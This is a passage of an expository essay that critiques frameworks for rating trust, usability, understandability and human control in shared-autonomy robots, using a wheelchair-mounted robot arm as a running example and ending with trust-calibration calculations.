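# Trust, understandability and human control as design criteria for human-AI collaboration in robotics

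## Robots that work with people, and how they learn to act

Human-robot collaboration is work in which a person and a robot act on the same physical task, together or in turns. For example, an assembler and a robot arm might fit a gearbox together, or a person in a wheelchair might direct a robot arm towards a cup. For most of the history of robotics, engineers specified in advance what the robot would do. Robots now increasingly get their behaviour from machine learning, where designers choose the data and the training method but don't write the rules the robot follows. Anyone who builds, buys or regulates such a robot has to ask whether the people around it trust it (and whether they should), can use it, understand what it is doing, and still control it and answer for what it does.

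### Out of the cage

A conventional industrial robot is an arm that repeats a programmed movement quickly and precisely, and it usually cannot detect a person in its path. Factories therefore fence it off, and opening the gate stops the arm. A collaborative robot, or "cobot", shares its workspace with people. It tends to be lighter and slower, and many models have joint sensors that detect contact.

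Safety depends on the whole application, not just the machine, so the term "collaborative robot" is misleading. BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of the international standard ISO 10218-2, does not use the term, because only an application can be collaborative. An application here includes the workpiece, the task program and the surrounding machinery as well as the arm. For example, an arm gentle enough to bump safely into someone's shoulder can injure them when it is holding a sheet of freshly cut steel.

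The standard covers three techniques that let people share a space with moving robots. With hand-guided control, the operator leads the arm by hand. With speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the person's distance, and the arm slows or stops before the gap becomes too small. Power and force limiting allows contact but caps how hard the arm may press or strike. The standard applies to workplaces where the operators are working adults and the public has restricted access or none. It excludes medical uses, household products and aids for people with physical impairments.

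A robot arm on a wheelchair, one of those excluded machines, raises the questions of human-robot collaboration more sharply than most factory robots do. For example, a user with little movement in her own arms might steer the robot arm with a joystick to get a drink, while a learned policy helps her.

She needs the help because a basic joystick moves in only two directions, while placing a gripper at any point in a room and at any angle takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. Opening or closing the fingers takes a seventh. Without help, she has to switch the joystick between modes, one for forwards and sideways, another for height, and others for the wrist and fingers, so fetching a cup takes a long string of small corrections. But a machine that does this work for her might pick up the wrong cup, or tip the right one over while it is a few centimetres from her face.

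### Policies, written and learned

A policy is the rule a robot uses to choose its next action from what it senses. *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a review of how people and learning systems work together, defines it as a mapping from observations or states to actions. For the wheelchair arm, the input might be a camera image, the current angle of every joint and the position of the joystick. The output might be a speed for each joint, which the policy recalculates many times a second. Any robot that acts on its own has a policy in this sense, even if no learning is involved.

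A hand-written controller is a policy that an engineer has spelled out step by step, such as moving the gripper to set coordinates, closing the fingers until the force sensor reaches a set reading, and lifting by ten centimetres. Better versions adjust using sensors, for instance by locating the cup with a camera before reaching for it. An engineer can read such a program line by line and, if the arm misbehaves, find the line at fault. But the program can fail when the kitchen changes, for example when the cup is made of glass and the camera can't detect it, when the handle faces the wall, or when somebody has left a spoon in the cup. Each surprise needs another rule, and the new rules interfere with the old ones. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026), a survey from Siemens and the University of Wuppertal, similarly describes classical controllers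 as deterministic but inflexible, and typically tailored to one robot, one environment and one task.

**Imitation learning** replaces the written rule with examples. Someone steers the arm to the cup many times while the system records the sensor readings and the demonstrator's movements at each instant. Training then fits a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, until its output in each recorded situation comes close to the demonstrator's movement. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning in which the situation is the input and the demonstrated movement is the correct output.

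Errors can compound in behavioural cloning because a robot's output changes its next input. When a program that sorts photographs gets one wrong, the next photograph is unaffected. But if a robot arm drifts a centimetre to the left, its camera view shifts too, and the policy faces a scene slightly unlike any in the recorded demonstrations. Its next movement is likely to be a little worse, which takes the arm further from what was recorded. A skilled demonstrator makes the problem harder to spot because she never lets the arm get into trouble, so she never shows how to recover. One remedy is to record recoveries on purpose. A different approach, inverse reinforcement learning, uses the demonstrations to work out what the demonstrator was trying to achieve, then trains a policy to achieve it.

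**Reinforcement learning** needs no demonstrations, only a way of scoring results. Its vocabulary is small. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as where the arm, the cup and the table are. An *action* is a movement available in that state. The *reward* is a number that rates how desirable the outcome is, say 1 when the cup reaches the user, 0 at every other moment, and a negative number for a spill. The robot tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy so as to collect more of them over time. Xiao and colleagues write the quantity that it tries to maximise, the expected return from a starting state s, as an infinite sum, which looks like this when written out:

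U(s) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … | s₀ = s ]

Here sₜ is the state after t steps, R(sₜ) is the reward in that state, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a reward of 1 adds about 0.37 to the return if it arrives after 100 steps, and about 0.13 after 200. A policy that maximises this sum will therefore favour reaching rewards sooner, even if the designer never specified speed. Whether it also keeps the tea in the cup depends on how large a penalty the designer set for spilling it. With reinforcement learning, people don't have to program the behaviour themselves, but someone still has to write the reward, and anything the reward leaves out has no influence on what the policy learns.

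Methods for finding a good policy fall into two broad groups, value-based and policy-based. Q-learning, the best-known value-based method, estimates the return to expect from each action in each state. After each action, it moves the estimate for that action part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action now available. Once the estimates settle, the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. A table can hold these estimates for a small board game but not for every combination of joint angles and camera images, so a neural network replaces the table and generalises between similar states. Policy-based methods learn the policy directly by adjusting the network's weights so that actions that turned out better than average become more likely.

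Both approaches take a lot of trial and error, and a real arm would break many cups in the process, so developers often train in simulation and transfer the result to the physical robot. They also have to handle states that the robot cannot fully observe. For example, a cereal box may hide the cup's handle, and a camera cannot show which of two cups the user has in mind. Developers usually either give the policy a history of observations instead of only the latest one, or have it maintain a *belief*, which is a probability for each state that the world might be in.

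**Vision-language-action models** are the most recent kind of learned policy. Each is a large neural network that takes camera images and a spoken or written instruction and outputs robot movements. When a user says "bring me the blue mug", the same network interprets the words and produces the motion. Developers often turn image fragments, words and movements into tokens, which are units in a shared format, so that they can train a single network on all of them from end to end. Kube and colleagues class these models as a subgroup of robotic foundation models, which learn from broad data and which developers can then adapt to new tasks or robots with little extra engineering. Some foundation models only plan, breaking an instruction such as "make tea" into steps and leaving the movements to a separate controller.

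Developers typically train a vision-language-action model by imitation on large collections of recorded robot movements, and some then improve it with rewards. It is therefore not really an alternative to imitation or reinforcement learning. With such a model, the arm can attempt a wider range of tasks, and the wheelchair user can ask for something in words.

### Why learned policies spread, and how far they have got

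People can pick up a cup without effort but cannot say how they do it, so engineers cannot write the skill down as instructions. Robots can instead learn from demonstrations or rewards, since it is far easier to show or recognise a good grasp than to specify one. Xiao and colleagues report that reinforcement learning has given robots motor skills such as grasping and walking "without explicit programming", often with better results than traditional control in unstructured settings. Factories also have a commercial reason to use learning. Kube and colleagues argue that control methods, not mechanics, increasingly limit collaborative robots, and that learning is most attractive where a plant makes many different products in small numbers and would otherwise have to reprogram the robot for each one. However, a learned policy has no lines of code that people can read to see how it works.

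Deployment is well behind the research. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in operation in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics (*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). But most deployed robots are still single-purpose units doing repetitive work, and the more versatile AI-driven ones "remain glitchy" (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, *What "Safe Robot" Means*, 2026). The federation says only about 7,000 humanoid robots were sold in 2025, many of them to research institutions and to companies that wanted training data (The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*).

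Kube and colleagues offer a reason for the gap. They rated 324 foundation models capable of handling objects against 149 criteria for industrial use, including safety, real-time operation and the cost of integration. Even the best models met only a fraction of the criteria, and they tended to do well in one or two areas and poorly elsewhere. The team used a language model to help make the 48,276 individual judgements and validated them against experts, so the overall pattern deserves more confidence than any single model's score. The criteria are also meant for industry, and a wheelchair user cares less about integration costs and more about whether a robot can handle hot tea safely.

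### Four ways of running the arm

Even if the wheelchair arm has a learned policy that finds and grasps cups fairly well, its designers still have to decide how much of the fetching the policy should do.

Under *direct teleoperation*, the user controls the robot's every movement with a joystick, including all the aiming, turning and gripping.

In *shared autonomy*, the user's commands and the robot's own decisions jointly determine the motion. For example, when a user pushes a joystick towards a shelf of cups, the robot's policy estimates from the direction which cup she wants, then adjusts the arm's path and turns its wrist to reach it. Designers decide how much influence the user and the robot each have.

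With *autonomy under a supervising human*, she asks for the cup and the arm fetches it on its own while she watches, ready to stop it.

In *full autonomy*, nobody watches the robot or is expected to step in. For example, the arm might bring water every two hours on a schedule set by a carer.

The same mistake has different consequences under each of these arrangements. Suppose the policy mistakes the sugar bowl for the cup. Under direct teleoperation the error does no harm, because the policy does not control the arm. In shared autonomy the user can see the arm going the wrong way and steer against it, but whether she can override the policy depends on how the designers combined the two signals. As a supervisor she has to notice the error and press stop in time, after perhaps fifty fetches without a mistake. Under full autonomy the robot brings her the sugar bowl, because she has no part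 in controlling it.

The choice among these arrangements is separate from the choice of policy. A hand-written routine can run unsupervised, while a vision-language-action model can be limited to making small adjustments to a user's joystick commands. The arrangement can also change during a single task. When fetching a drink, for example, the user might steer towards the shelf, let the arm do the grasping, and take over again to drink.

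### What makes something a design criterion

Designers need criteria to choose between such arrangements. A design criterion is a measurable property that a system can have to different degrees and that may have to be traded against other properties. Weight is a simple example, because a lighter robot arm usually lifts less. A requirement, by contrast, sets a threshold for such a property, which a system either meets or fails. The limits on contact force for collaborative applications are requirements.

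A robot's reliability rate means little unless we know how often the robot acts and what happens when it fails. Rachman and colleagues point out that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time still makes 100 mistakes a day if it makes 10,000 movements. At the same rate, a wheelchair arm that fetches ten cups a day fails about once every ten days. That failure might be a nuisance if the cup holds cold water, but it might cause an injury if the cup holds hot coffee.

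Trust, usability, understandability and human control are harder to measure than weight or reliability, because each depends on the person as well as the machine. A joystick-controlled robot arm that is easy to use for someone with a steady hand may exhaust someone with a tremor. The criteria can also conflict. If designers let the robot's policy steer more of the movement when the arm fetches a drink, the user makes fewer joystick movements and gets her drink sooner, but she has less control over what the arm does on the way.

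## How frameworks rate collaborative systems

Building several versions of a wheelchair arm and testing each with users is slow and expensive. Designers can instead start from a framework, which lists important properties and sometimes grades types of design on them. Xiao and colleagues offer one for systems that use reinforcement learning. They grade five ways of involving people as low, moderate or high on each of three properties, which they call pillars. Shared autonomy, one of the five, rates high on trust and usability and moderate on understandability. A designer who took these grades at face value would choose it for the wheelchair arm.

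### The three pillars and where they came from

Xiao and colleagues define *trust* as a person's willingness to accept and rely on an AI system's suggestions or decisions, and to share tasks with it. *Usability* is how effectively and efficiently the system lets someone reach a goal, with little friction or mental strain. They extend the term to cover how well the system adapts to its user. The wheelchair arm, for example, might give more help late in the day, when its user's hand is tired. *Understandability*, which they treat as a synonym for explainability, is the system's ability to communicate the reasons for its decisions in a form people can understand.

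The frameworks also hold that better usability and understandability tend to raise trust, and that trust in turn affects how people perceive a system's usability and its explanations. If that is right, the three grades overlap. For example, a clear explanation of why a robot arm reached for the left-hand cup would count toward both understandability and trust.

Xiao and colleagues support their claim that trust, understandability and human control are the fundamental pillars by citing a review of how researchers test explanations on users, Naveed, Stevens and Robin-Kern's *An Overview of the Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024). The review's three main areas of measurement, however, are understandability, usability and integrity. It does list trust alongside understandability and control among examples of what researchers measure when they test explanations on less experienced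 people with simple tasks. An older survey, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), comes closer to the three pillars. It groups 97 user studies by whether they measured trust, understanding, usability, or how well the person and the AI performed together. The framework of Xiao and colleagues has no separate pillar for joint performance.

Both of these earlier reviews are about explanations, such as a message telling a loan applicant why a program rejected her. The sectors that Naveed and colleagues list include health care, the courts, finance and online shopping, but not robotics. Explaining a loan decision involves no physical movement, so people testing the explanation don't have to consider who controls the movement. This may be why the pillars leave out human control, which is an obvious concern with a robot arm.

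### Five ways of involving people

**Learning from human feedback** means that the robot acts and a person then judges what it did, for instance with a score or by saying which of two attempts was better. One common technique, reward shaping, turns the judgement into a number and adds it to the ordinary reward:

R = Rₑ + Rₕ

Rₑ is the reward from the environment and Rₕ is the reward from the person. Nobody can score every movement, so a method called TAMER trains a model, Ĥ, to predict the feedback the person would give to action a in state s, and sets Rₕ(s, a) = βĤ(s, a). The weight β shrinks over time, so the person's feedback counts most early in training. If the person keeps giving the robot arm low scores for swinging close to her face, the policy should learn to take a wider path.

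Learning from human demonstrations covers behavioural cloning, inverse reinforcement learning and interactive imitation learning, in which a person corrects the robot while it is learning. In Kelly and colleagues' version, HG-DAgger, a human expert takes full control whenever she sees the robot heading into an unsafe state. The system records her actions until the robot is safe again, so its training data include the recoveries that ordinary demonstrations lack.

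**Shared autonomy**, in which the user and the robot steer together, differs from both because the person is involved during training and also while the robot does its job.

**Human-in-the-loop querying** lets the robot choose the most useful moments to ask for help, whereas in ordinary feedback the person comments on whatever the robot does. The wheelchair arm might show its user two paths to her mouth and ask which she prefers, or stop in front of two similar mugs and ask which one she wants.

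**Explainable reinforcement learning** has the robot give reasons for its actions. It might highlight the part of the camera image that most influenced a movement, state in a sentence why it chose one cup over another, or show what it would have done if the other cup had been nearer. The explanation does not directly change the policy, but it may help a person give better corrections.

Xiao and colleagues give these fifteen grades, each with a short reason:

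| Approach | Trust | Usability | Understandability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | High: aligns the AI with human values | Moderate: adapts to people's workflows | Low: shows little of the reasoning |
| Human demonstrations | Moderate: learns reliable behaviour from the examples | High: people find it easy to provide examples | Moderate: behaviour shows patterns, but the reasoning may stay opaque |
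| Shared autonomy | High: human guidance makes the AI's actions more reliable | High: the AI helps without taking full control | Moderate: sharing control makes behaviour partly transparent |
| Querying a human | High: human feedback ensures reliable decisions | High: people can guide the AI interactively | Moderate: the queries reveal part of the reasoning |
| Explainable reinforcement learning | High: explanations make decisions more reliable | Moderate: users can act on the explanations but need some expertise | High: gives a clear rationale for actions |

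Eight of the table's fifteen grades are high and one is low. Trust barely distinguishes the approaches, since four of the five score high. Shared autonomy and querying have identical grades, so the table gives no basis for choosing between them. It also has no row for direct teleoperation or full autonomy, the obvious alternatives to shared autonomy for a wheelchair arm.

The five approaches can be used together. A manufacturer could train a robot arm on demonstrations, refine it with feedback, run it under shared autonomy, let it ask questions when it is unsure and have it explain its actions afterwards. Xiao and colleagues say that real systems often combine the approaches in this way, but they give no rule for combining the grades, so this arm would be rated low, moderate and high on understandability at the same time.

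### The case for shared autonomy, premise by premise

The table's reason for shared autonomy's high trust grade is that human guidance makes the robot more reliable. The accompanying text has a fuller argument, in which people "retain ultimate control and accountability" while benefiting from the AI's support. With its unstated step filled in, the argument runs as follows:

1. The person keeps ultimate control of the task and stays accountable for it.
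2. The robot contributes abilities that she lacks, such as precision.
3. Her control and the robot's help together produce more reliable and more acceptable results.
4. People trust systems that produce reliable and acceptable results.
5. So shared autonomy strongly increases trust.

Premises 2 and 3 have some experimental support. Xiao and colleagues' review describes a study in which Backman and colleagues had 28 people land a drone with and without a learned assistant. With the assistant, participants at every skill level did at least as well as the most experienced pilots did alone, and their workload fell. The review doesn't mention any effect on trust.

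Premise 1 holds for some shared-autonomy systems in the review and fails for others. Schaff and Walter designed an assistant that makes the smallest correction needed to keep a person's commands within certain constraints, so the person keeps authority over the motion. Li and colleagues built an assistant, tested in a simulated moon landing, that overrides human inputs it classes as unsafe. The person using it therefore does not have ultimate control, though overriding may well be the better design when they are about to crash.

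Premise 4 skips a step between reliability and trust. A reliable arm deserves trust, but whether its user trusts it depends on what she has seen it do, what others have told her about it and how badly a spill would hurt. Even after the arm has worked perfectly for a month, she may still refuse to let it carry tea.

Retained control also seems an odd reason for trust, if trust means willingness to rely on the machine. The more of the movement the operator controls herself, the less she has to rely on the robot. Under direct teleoperation she controls all of it, so the argument would seem to give teleoperation an even higher trust grade than shared autonomy, although she trusts the robot with hardly anything. The argument may instead mean that knowing she can stop the arm makes her willing to let it do more. That could well be true, but it is a claim about how people behave and needs behavioral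 evidence. An experimenter could test it by giving people the same arm with and without a working override.

The usability grade is based on the argument that the robot helps without requiring the user to give up control entirely, so it fits naturally into the way she works. This assumes that she wants to keep some control at every stage. For someone whose hand shakes, holding a joystick steady through the whole reach may be tiring, and she might find it easier to point at a cup and let the robot arm do the rest. Full autonomy would then be more usable by Xiao and colleagues' own definition, which requires little friction and little strain.

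The rationale for the understandability rating is that users gain partial insight into the robot's reasoning by watching and influencing what it does, although the learned policy stays partly opaque. Sharing control can also make the robot harder to understand. If the user pushes the joystick forwards and the arm drifts left, she may not know whether the policy misidentified the sugar bowl as her cup or her own hand slipped. If the arm moved entirely by itself, she would know where the movement came from.

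### What stands behind the grades

Xiao and colleagues do not explain how they arrived at the grades. They do not define what separates moderate from high, and they describe no panel of raters or user data behind the table. The grades are their own judgement and are not fully consistent with the text, where they credit human feedback with "partial support" for understandability but grade it low in the table.

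Expert judgement of this sort is useful. The paper reviews a large literature, and most of its one-line reasons for the grades are sensible. But nobody can check the grades or say how much another group of experts' grades would differ.

The paper also presents three case studies as verifying the trust pillar, among other things, but none of them provides the missing data.

One concerns a learned policy that advises maize farmers in Iowa on when to apply fertiliser and how much. The authors wanted a policy that farmers would trust, so they wrote a formula for trust:

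T = T(ability) × T(benevolence) × T(integrity)

Ability compares the policy's yield, its total nitrogen and its number of applications with American averages for 1999. The authors set integrity to 1, on the assumption that a research group with outstanding expertise in the field will produce transparent and fair policies. Benevolence depends on L, the amount of nitrate that leaches out of the soil, compared with 0.26 kilograms per hectare under a standard expert strategy:

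T(benevolence) = 1 − |L − 0.26| / 0.26

A strategy that leached no nitrate would score zero for benevolence and therefore zero for trust. The paper justifies this by arguing that farmers might suspect that a very clean strategy puts the environment ahead of their interests. Perhaps some would, but the formula doesn't use any farmers' answers. The paper's conclusion states that the trust-aware policy increased farmers' acceptance "in user studies", but the case study reports only simulations.

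In another case study, a robot carries supplies around a simulated medical clinic, a four-by-four grid, under ethical rules such as removing hazardous waste as soon as it detects any. The authors say the study shows that explicit ethical guarantees are essential if people are to rely on AI where safety is critical. The simulation included no doctors or patients, so the study could not measure their reliance on the robot.

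The only case study with human participants had students choose among five slot machines over 200 rounds, with an AI recommending one each time. Every fifth round, the students rated how likely they were to follow its advice. The researchers fitted a model of trust to the choices and compared its predictions with the ratings. The paper reports results for four people and calls the data preliminary. The model tracked the ratings reasonably well for two of the four, but for the other two it fitted worse, by the usual statistical measure, than predicting each person's average rating. An experiment about gambling advice also provides little evidence about which of the five approaches deserves a high grade for trust in a robot.

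Some problems with the grades would remain even with better data, because Xiao and colleagues grade whole families of methods, and the members of a family can be very different. They distinguish classical shared autonomy, in which engineers write the rules for combining the two sets of commands, from versions that learn how to assist. They call the classical kind predictable and often easier to verify, and say the learned kind still has problems with safety and interpretability. Yet they grade both "moderate" for understandability.

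The table also treats more trust as better. In their text, however, Xiao and colleagues warn against over-trust. They cite an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed advice just because it was labelled "AI-generated", even when it contradicted the evidence they had. A product with that effect would get a high trust grade. Designers need calibrated trust, which matches what the robot can actually do, and a scale from low to high doesn't measure that match.

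Several of the reasons in the trust column concern the robot's reliability rather than people's attitudes to it, and one doesn't even support reliability. According to the table, explanations make the AI's decisions more reliable, but if the arm has already grasped the wrong cup, explaining why doesn't correct the mistake. A better reason, given in the text, is that explanations let users check whether the robot's actions match their goals.

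Most importantly for a robot, the table doesn't grade control and accountability separately, but counts them only as reasons for trust. Suppose a manufacturer updates the wheelchair arm to ignore the joystick for the last ten centimetres before the user's mouth, and this makes spills rarer. Her trust might well go up, but she could no longer turn the cup away when she most needs to, and no grade in the table would go down to reflect that loss.

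### Questions instead of grades

A framework can avoid some of these problems by not giving grades. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and civil-society groups. Its *Human-AI Collaboration Framework and Case Studies* (2019) consists of 36 questions about a particular system. Eleven are about the collaboration, twelve about the situation, nine about the AI system and four about the person using it. The questions cover whether the goals are clear, how serious a failure would be, how predictable the system is, whether it can communicate how confident it is, and whether the user has a disability, among other things.

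The framework does not prescribe right answers. According to its introduction, two people may answer differently about the same system, and readers may disagree with the published examples. Partnership on AI regards such disagreement as useful because a design team that argues over an answer has to state its assumptions.

One question is how much agency the human and the AI system each have, on a scale of none, limited, moderate, high and full. This is close to the criterion of control, which is missing from the three pillars. The framework comes with seven worked cases, each by a different writer, and two are especially relevant to robots that share control with a person.

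Lama Nachman of Intel writes about communication aids for people with motor neuron disease, who gradually lose the ability to move and speak. Existing aids mostly let users type with their eyes or whatever movement they have left, while software predicts words. With word prediction, Stephen Hawking typed less than a tenth of the characters he produced. Nachman describes a more collaborative system that would listen to the conversation and suggest whole replies for the user to pick from.

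Nachman answers the question about human agency with "Hard to tell". In principle the user has full agency, because she can always ignore the suggestions and type what she wants, but her disability makes typing so slow that in some sense she has less. Nachman says that who contributes more to the decisions depends on the measure, since the AI produces most of the letters while the person supplies the ideas and the direction. Nachman is also unsure how to answer the question about trust, because a well-meant system could still be open to misuse.

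In Kwon Choi of Samsung wrote the case on self-driving cars and their passengers. He rates human agency as moderate and the AI's as high, because the car takes the lead and people can step in. He also rates the consequences of failure as high. On trust, he says only that people must trust the car if they are to use it. This treats trust as a condition for selling the car and leaves open whether the car is trustworthy.

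The weakness of this approach is that writers judge human agency by different standards, so nobody can use their answers to rank the systems. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership, writing about voice assistants, gives the human full agency because she can switch the device off or get rid of it. Choi calls a passenger's agency moderate, though the passenger can step in too. Nachman cannot decide how much agency to give a patient who can always type for herself.

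These answers don't rest on much more evidence than the grades of Xiao and colleagues. They are also one person's judgement, and Leibowicz says she doesn't use a voice assistant herself. Their advantage is that each covers a particular kind of system in a particular setting and includes doubts along with the verdict. The framework also has a gap, because its introduction names responsibility for specific decisions as a concern, but none of its 36 questions is about who has to answer for the harm if something goes wrong.

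### The wheelchair arm under both frameworks

The right-hand column of the table below answers the Partnership's questions for an imagined robot arm that learned to grasp from demonstrations and shares control with its user. The arm has no screen or voice, and the user can switch off its help and go back to steering in separate joystick modes. The middle column repeats the grades for shared autonomy from the table above.

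| | Xiao and colleagues | Partnership on AI's questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | High | Depends on the arm's record with each kind of drink |
| Usability | High | Depends on her disability and her experience with such devices |
| Understandability | Moderate | The arm cannot tell her how confident it is or why it chose a cup |
| Control | No grade; a reason for high trust | Full in principle, less in practice because steering alone is slow |
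| Consequences of failure | No grade | Low for cold water, high for hot coffee |
| Accountability | No grade; a reason for high trust | No question |

The two frameworks draw different conclusions from the user's ability to take over at any time. For Xiao and colleagues, this is a reason to expect trust, while Nachman's reasoning raises the question of how much time and effort taking over requires. Suppose fetching a mug takes one minute with the robot arm's help and ten without it. When the arm goes for the wrong mug, the user can switch it off and fetch the right one herself, but by the third time that week she will probably accept the wrong one. Anyone counting how often she overrides the arm would then conclude that she trusts it. Nachman saw the same problem with suggested replies. A user may accept a sentence she doesn't quite mean because it is quick, so Nachman proposes letting her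 flag it as a poor suggestion and having the system ask her about it later.

The frameworks also differ in whether they consider how bad a failure would be. The Partnership's questions cover this, but shared autonomy gets the same grades in the ratings table whether the arm carries water or hot coffee. A team using the questions might let the arm steer freely with cold drinks and give the user a much stronger override with hot ones.

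The table has the practical advantage of giving an answer. If a team has a week to choose an approach to prototype, a rough ranking with reasons is more useful than 36 open questions. The ranking is much less useful for deciding whether the finished arm is good enough.

### Replacing judgements with measurements

The disagreement about control is partly about facts, and a team could settle much of it by testing. Usability already has familiar measures. Xiao and colleagues note that researchers have often assessed it by efficiency, accuracy and error rates, citing a review and framework for evaluating human-AI collaboration by Fragiadakis and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues did not use any of these measures for their own usability grades.

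Naveed and colleagues describe how to measure a vague property. They write about explanations, but their steps work just as well for a robot. Researchers first define the purpose of the test, including the application and the people it is for. They then choose what to measure and how to observe it or ask about it, preferably with a measure that others have already validated. Finally, they decide who will take part, whether to use a working system or a mock-up, whether to test in a laboratory or in ordinary life, and how to collect the data.

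An evaluation of the wheelchair arm might test whether users with weak hands can overrule it. The team could have the arm reach for the wrong cup in one fetch out of ten, without warning, and record how often the user redirects it before it touches the cup and how long she then takes to get the right one. Comparing the same arm with its help switched on and off would show how much time an override adds. Xiao and colleagues' premise about control is close to the truth for this arm and this user if she redirects it nine times out of ten and loses only a few seconds, but false for her if she gives up half the time.

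Tests like this are too rare, at least in research on explainable AI. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier review by Nauta and colleagues, in which only 22% of the work included a user study. *On the Design and Evaluation of Human-centered Explainable AI Systems* (2025) reviews 65 user studies and proposes design goals based on them. It still finds evaluation too technical and not focused enough on what users need.

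Researchers who run user studies often recruit stand-ins for the intended users through online panels, and Naveed and colleagues found that many studies leave the intended users unclear. This could easily lead to the wrong rating for a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm. Volunteers with strong, steady hands can make joystick corrections quickly, so they would find the arm easy to overrule, and their results would support a high grade that the intended users might not give.

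## Trust and whether it is deserved

A user who refuses to let her wheelchair-mounted robotic arm carry tea may be right or wrong, depending on how often the arm spills, how badly hot tea would burn her and how hard it is to get the tea another way. If she rates her trust in the arm at three out of ten, the rating describes only her expectations. To find out whether the arm deserves more trust, a design team has to compare those expectations with the arm's record.

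### Two definitions of trust

Research on trust in robots draws mainly on two definitions. One comes from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people come to use automated systems well or badly. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A user would have no need to trust a robot arm that could never fail, or whose failures did no harm.

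*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. The trusting person expects the other party to do something that matters to her. The paper is about people at work and limits the definition to parties who seem to act of their own will, so it doesn't apply straightforwardly to a robot arm.

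Lee and See explain how trust as an attitude relates to trust as a willingness. Beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a user has seen the arm carry thirty mugs without a spill (a belief), so she expects it to manage the next one (an attitude). She decides to let it (an intention) and takes her hand off the joystick (behaviour). Trust in Lee and See's sense is the expectation, while the willingness that Mayer and colleagues describe is closer to the decision. Perceived risk affects whether the expectation leads to the decision, so she might let the arm carry water but not tea, even though her opinion of it is the same.

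The words about monitoring and control matter for shared autonomy, which Xiao and colleagues rate high on trust partly because the person keeps ultimate control. People can cooperate without trust when something else limits the harm. In an example from Mayer and colleagues, an employee works with a coworker he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish that coworker for any damage. A stop button can likewise make the wheelchair user less vulnerable, so she may use the arm more without trusting it more.

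Predictability isn't enough for trust. If a boss always punishes whoever brings bad news, employees can predict his reaction, so they don't tell him any. A robot arm that crushes every paper cup is also predictable, but people wouldn't trust it to handle one.

### Where trust, reliance, compliance and trustworthiness come apart

Reliance is what a person does, such as letting the arm act without stepping in. She may trust the arm and still not rely on it, perhaps because it takes a minute to start and her carer is standing next to the kettle. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automated system but have no time to switch it on, or who find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. She may also rely on the arm without trusting it. If she is alone late in the evening and her hand is tired, she may let the arm bring her tea even though she half expects a spill, because she would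 otherwise go thirsty.

Compliance is doing what a robot asks or advises. Suppose the arm sounds an alarm when it detects a hot drink, so that she keeps her head back. She may comply even if she thinks the alarm is usually wrong, because leaning back is no trouble. She *relies* on the alarm when it stays silent and she drinks without checking the temperature. An alarm that often goes off for cold drinks but never misses a hot one annoys people who comply with it, but they are right to rely on its silence.

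In a 2015 experiment by Salem and colleagues, a home robot behaved either correctly or erratically. People judged the erratic robot less trustworthy, but its errors did not clearly make them less willing to carry out its odd requests, such as pouring orange juice onto a plant.

A robot's trustworthiness is its actual ability to do what people trust it to do. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that deserved more trust than it got. It could clear every object from a table, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving a wine glass because they were afraid the glass would break. Too much trust has caused serious accidents. Lee and See cite the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

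Trustworthiness also depends on the job. In *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) propose a method for assessing each member of a human-machine team separately for each task and role, based on competence, willingness and external conditions. For example, a teammate too weak to carry a heavy object alone may still be able to help someone else carry it. Willingness is hard to apply to a robot arm, but competence and external conditions apply well. An arm that can handle glass safely may still miss it when low sun shines into the camera. There is little evidence so far that the method helps designers, since the evaluation consisted of two interviews with two people each and a focus group of five.

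### How good the arm has to be

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Over-trust exceeds the machine's ability and tends to lead to misuse, where people rely on the machine when they shouldn't. Under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, falls short of the machine's ability and tends to lead to disuse, where people reject help that would have been useful.

A simple calculation shows when relying on the arm is worthwhile. Suppose it succeeds with 90% of rigid cups and 55% of soft ones, such as thin plastic beakers. On a scale that combines mess, pain and effort, the user rates a spill at 10, steering the arm by hand without the policy's help at 2, and a successful fetch by the arm at 0. Assume also that she never spills when steering by hand.

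If p is the arm's chance of success, relying on it costs her 10 × (1 − p) on average. That is less than 2 when

10(1 − p) < 2, so p > 0.8

She should therefore rely on the arm when it succeeds more than 80% of the time. For a rigid cup, the average loss from relying on it is 1, half the loss from steering by hand. For a soft cup, it is 4.5, more than twice the loss from steering by hand. So she should let the arm fetch the mugs and steer it herself for the beakers.

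In general, relying on the arm is worthwhile when its probability of success, p, exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the loss from doing the task by hand to the loss from a failure. This threshold depends on the drink, even when the arm's competence stays the same. If the drink is cold water and a spill is a loss of only 4, the threshold falls to 50% and the arm is reliable enough even with the soft cups. If the drink is scalding coffee and a spill is a loss of 40, the threshold rises to 95% and the arm isn't reliable enough with either kind of cup.

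Now suppose she thinks of the arm as having one overall success rate. Even if she gets that rate exactly right, it leads her astray:

| Share of rigid cups | Overall success rate | What the overall rate suggests | Average cost of doing that | Average cost of relying for rigid cups only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 72.5% | Never rely | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 83% | Always rely | 1.7 | 1.2 |

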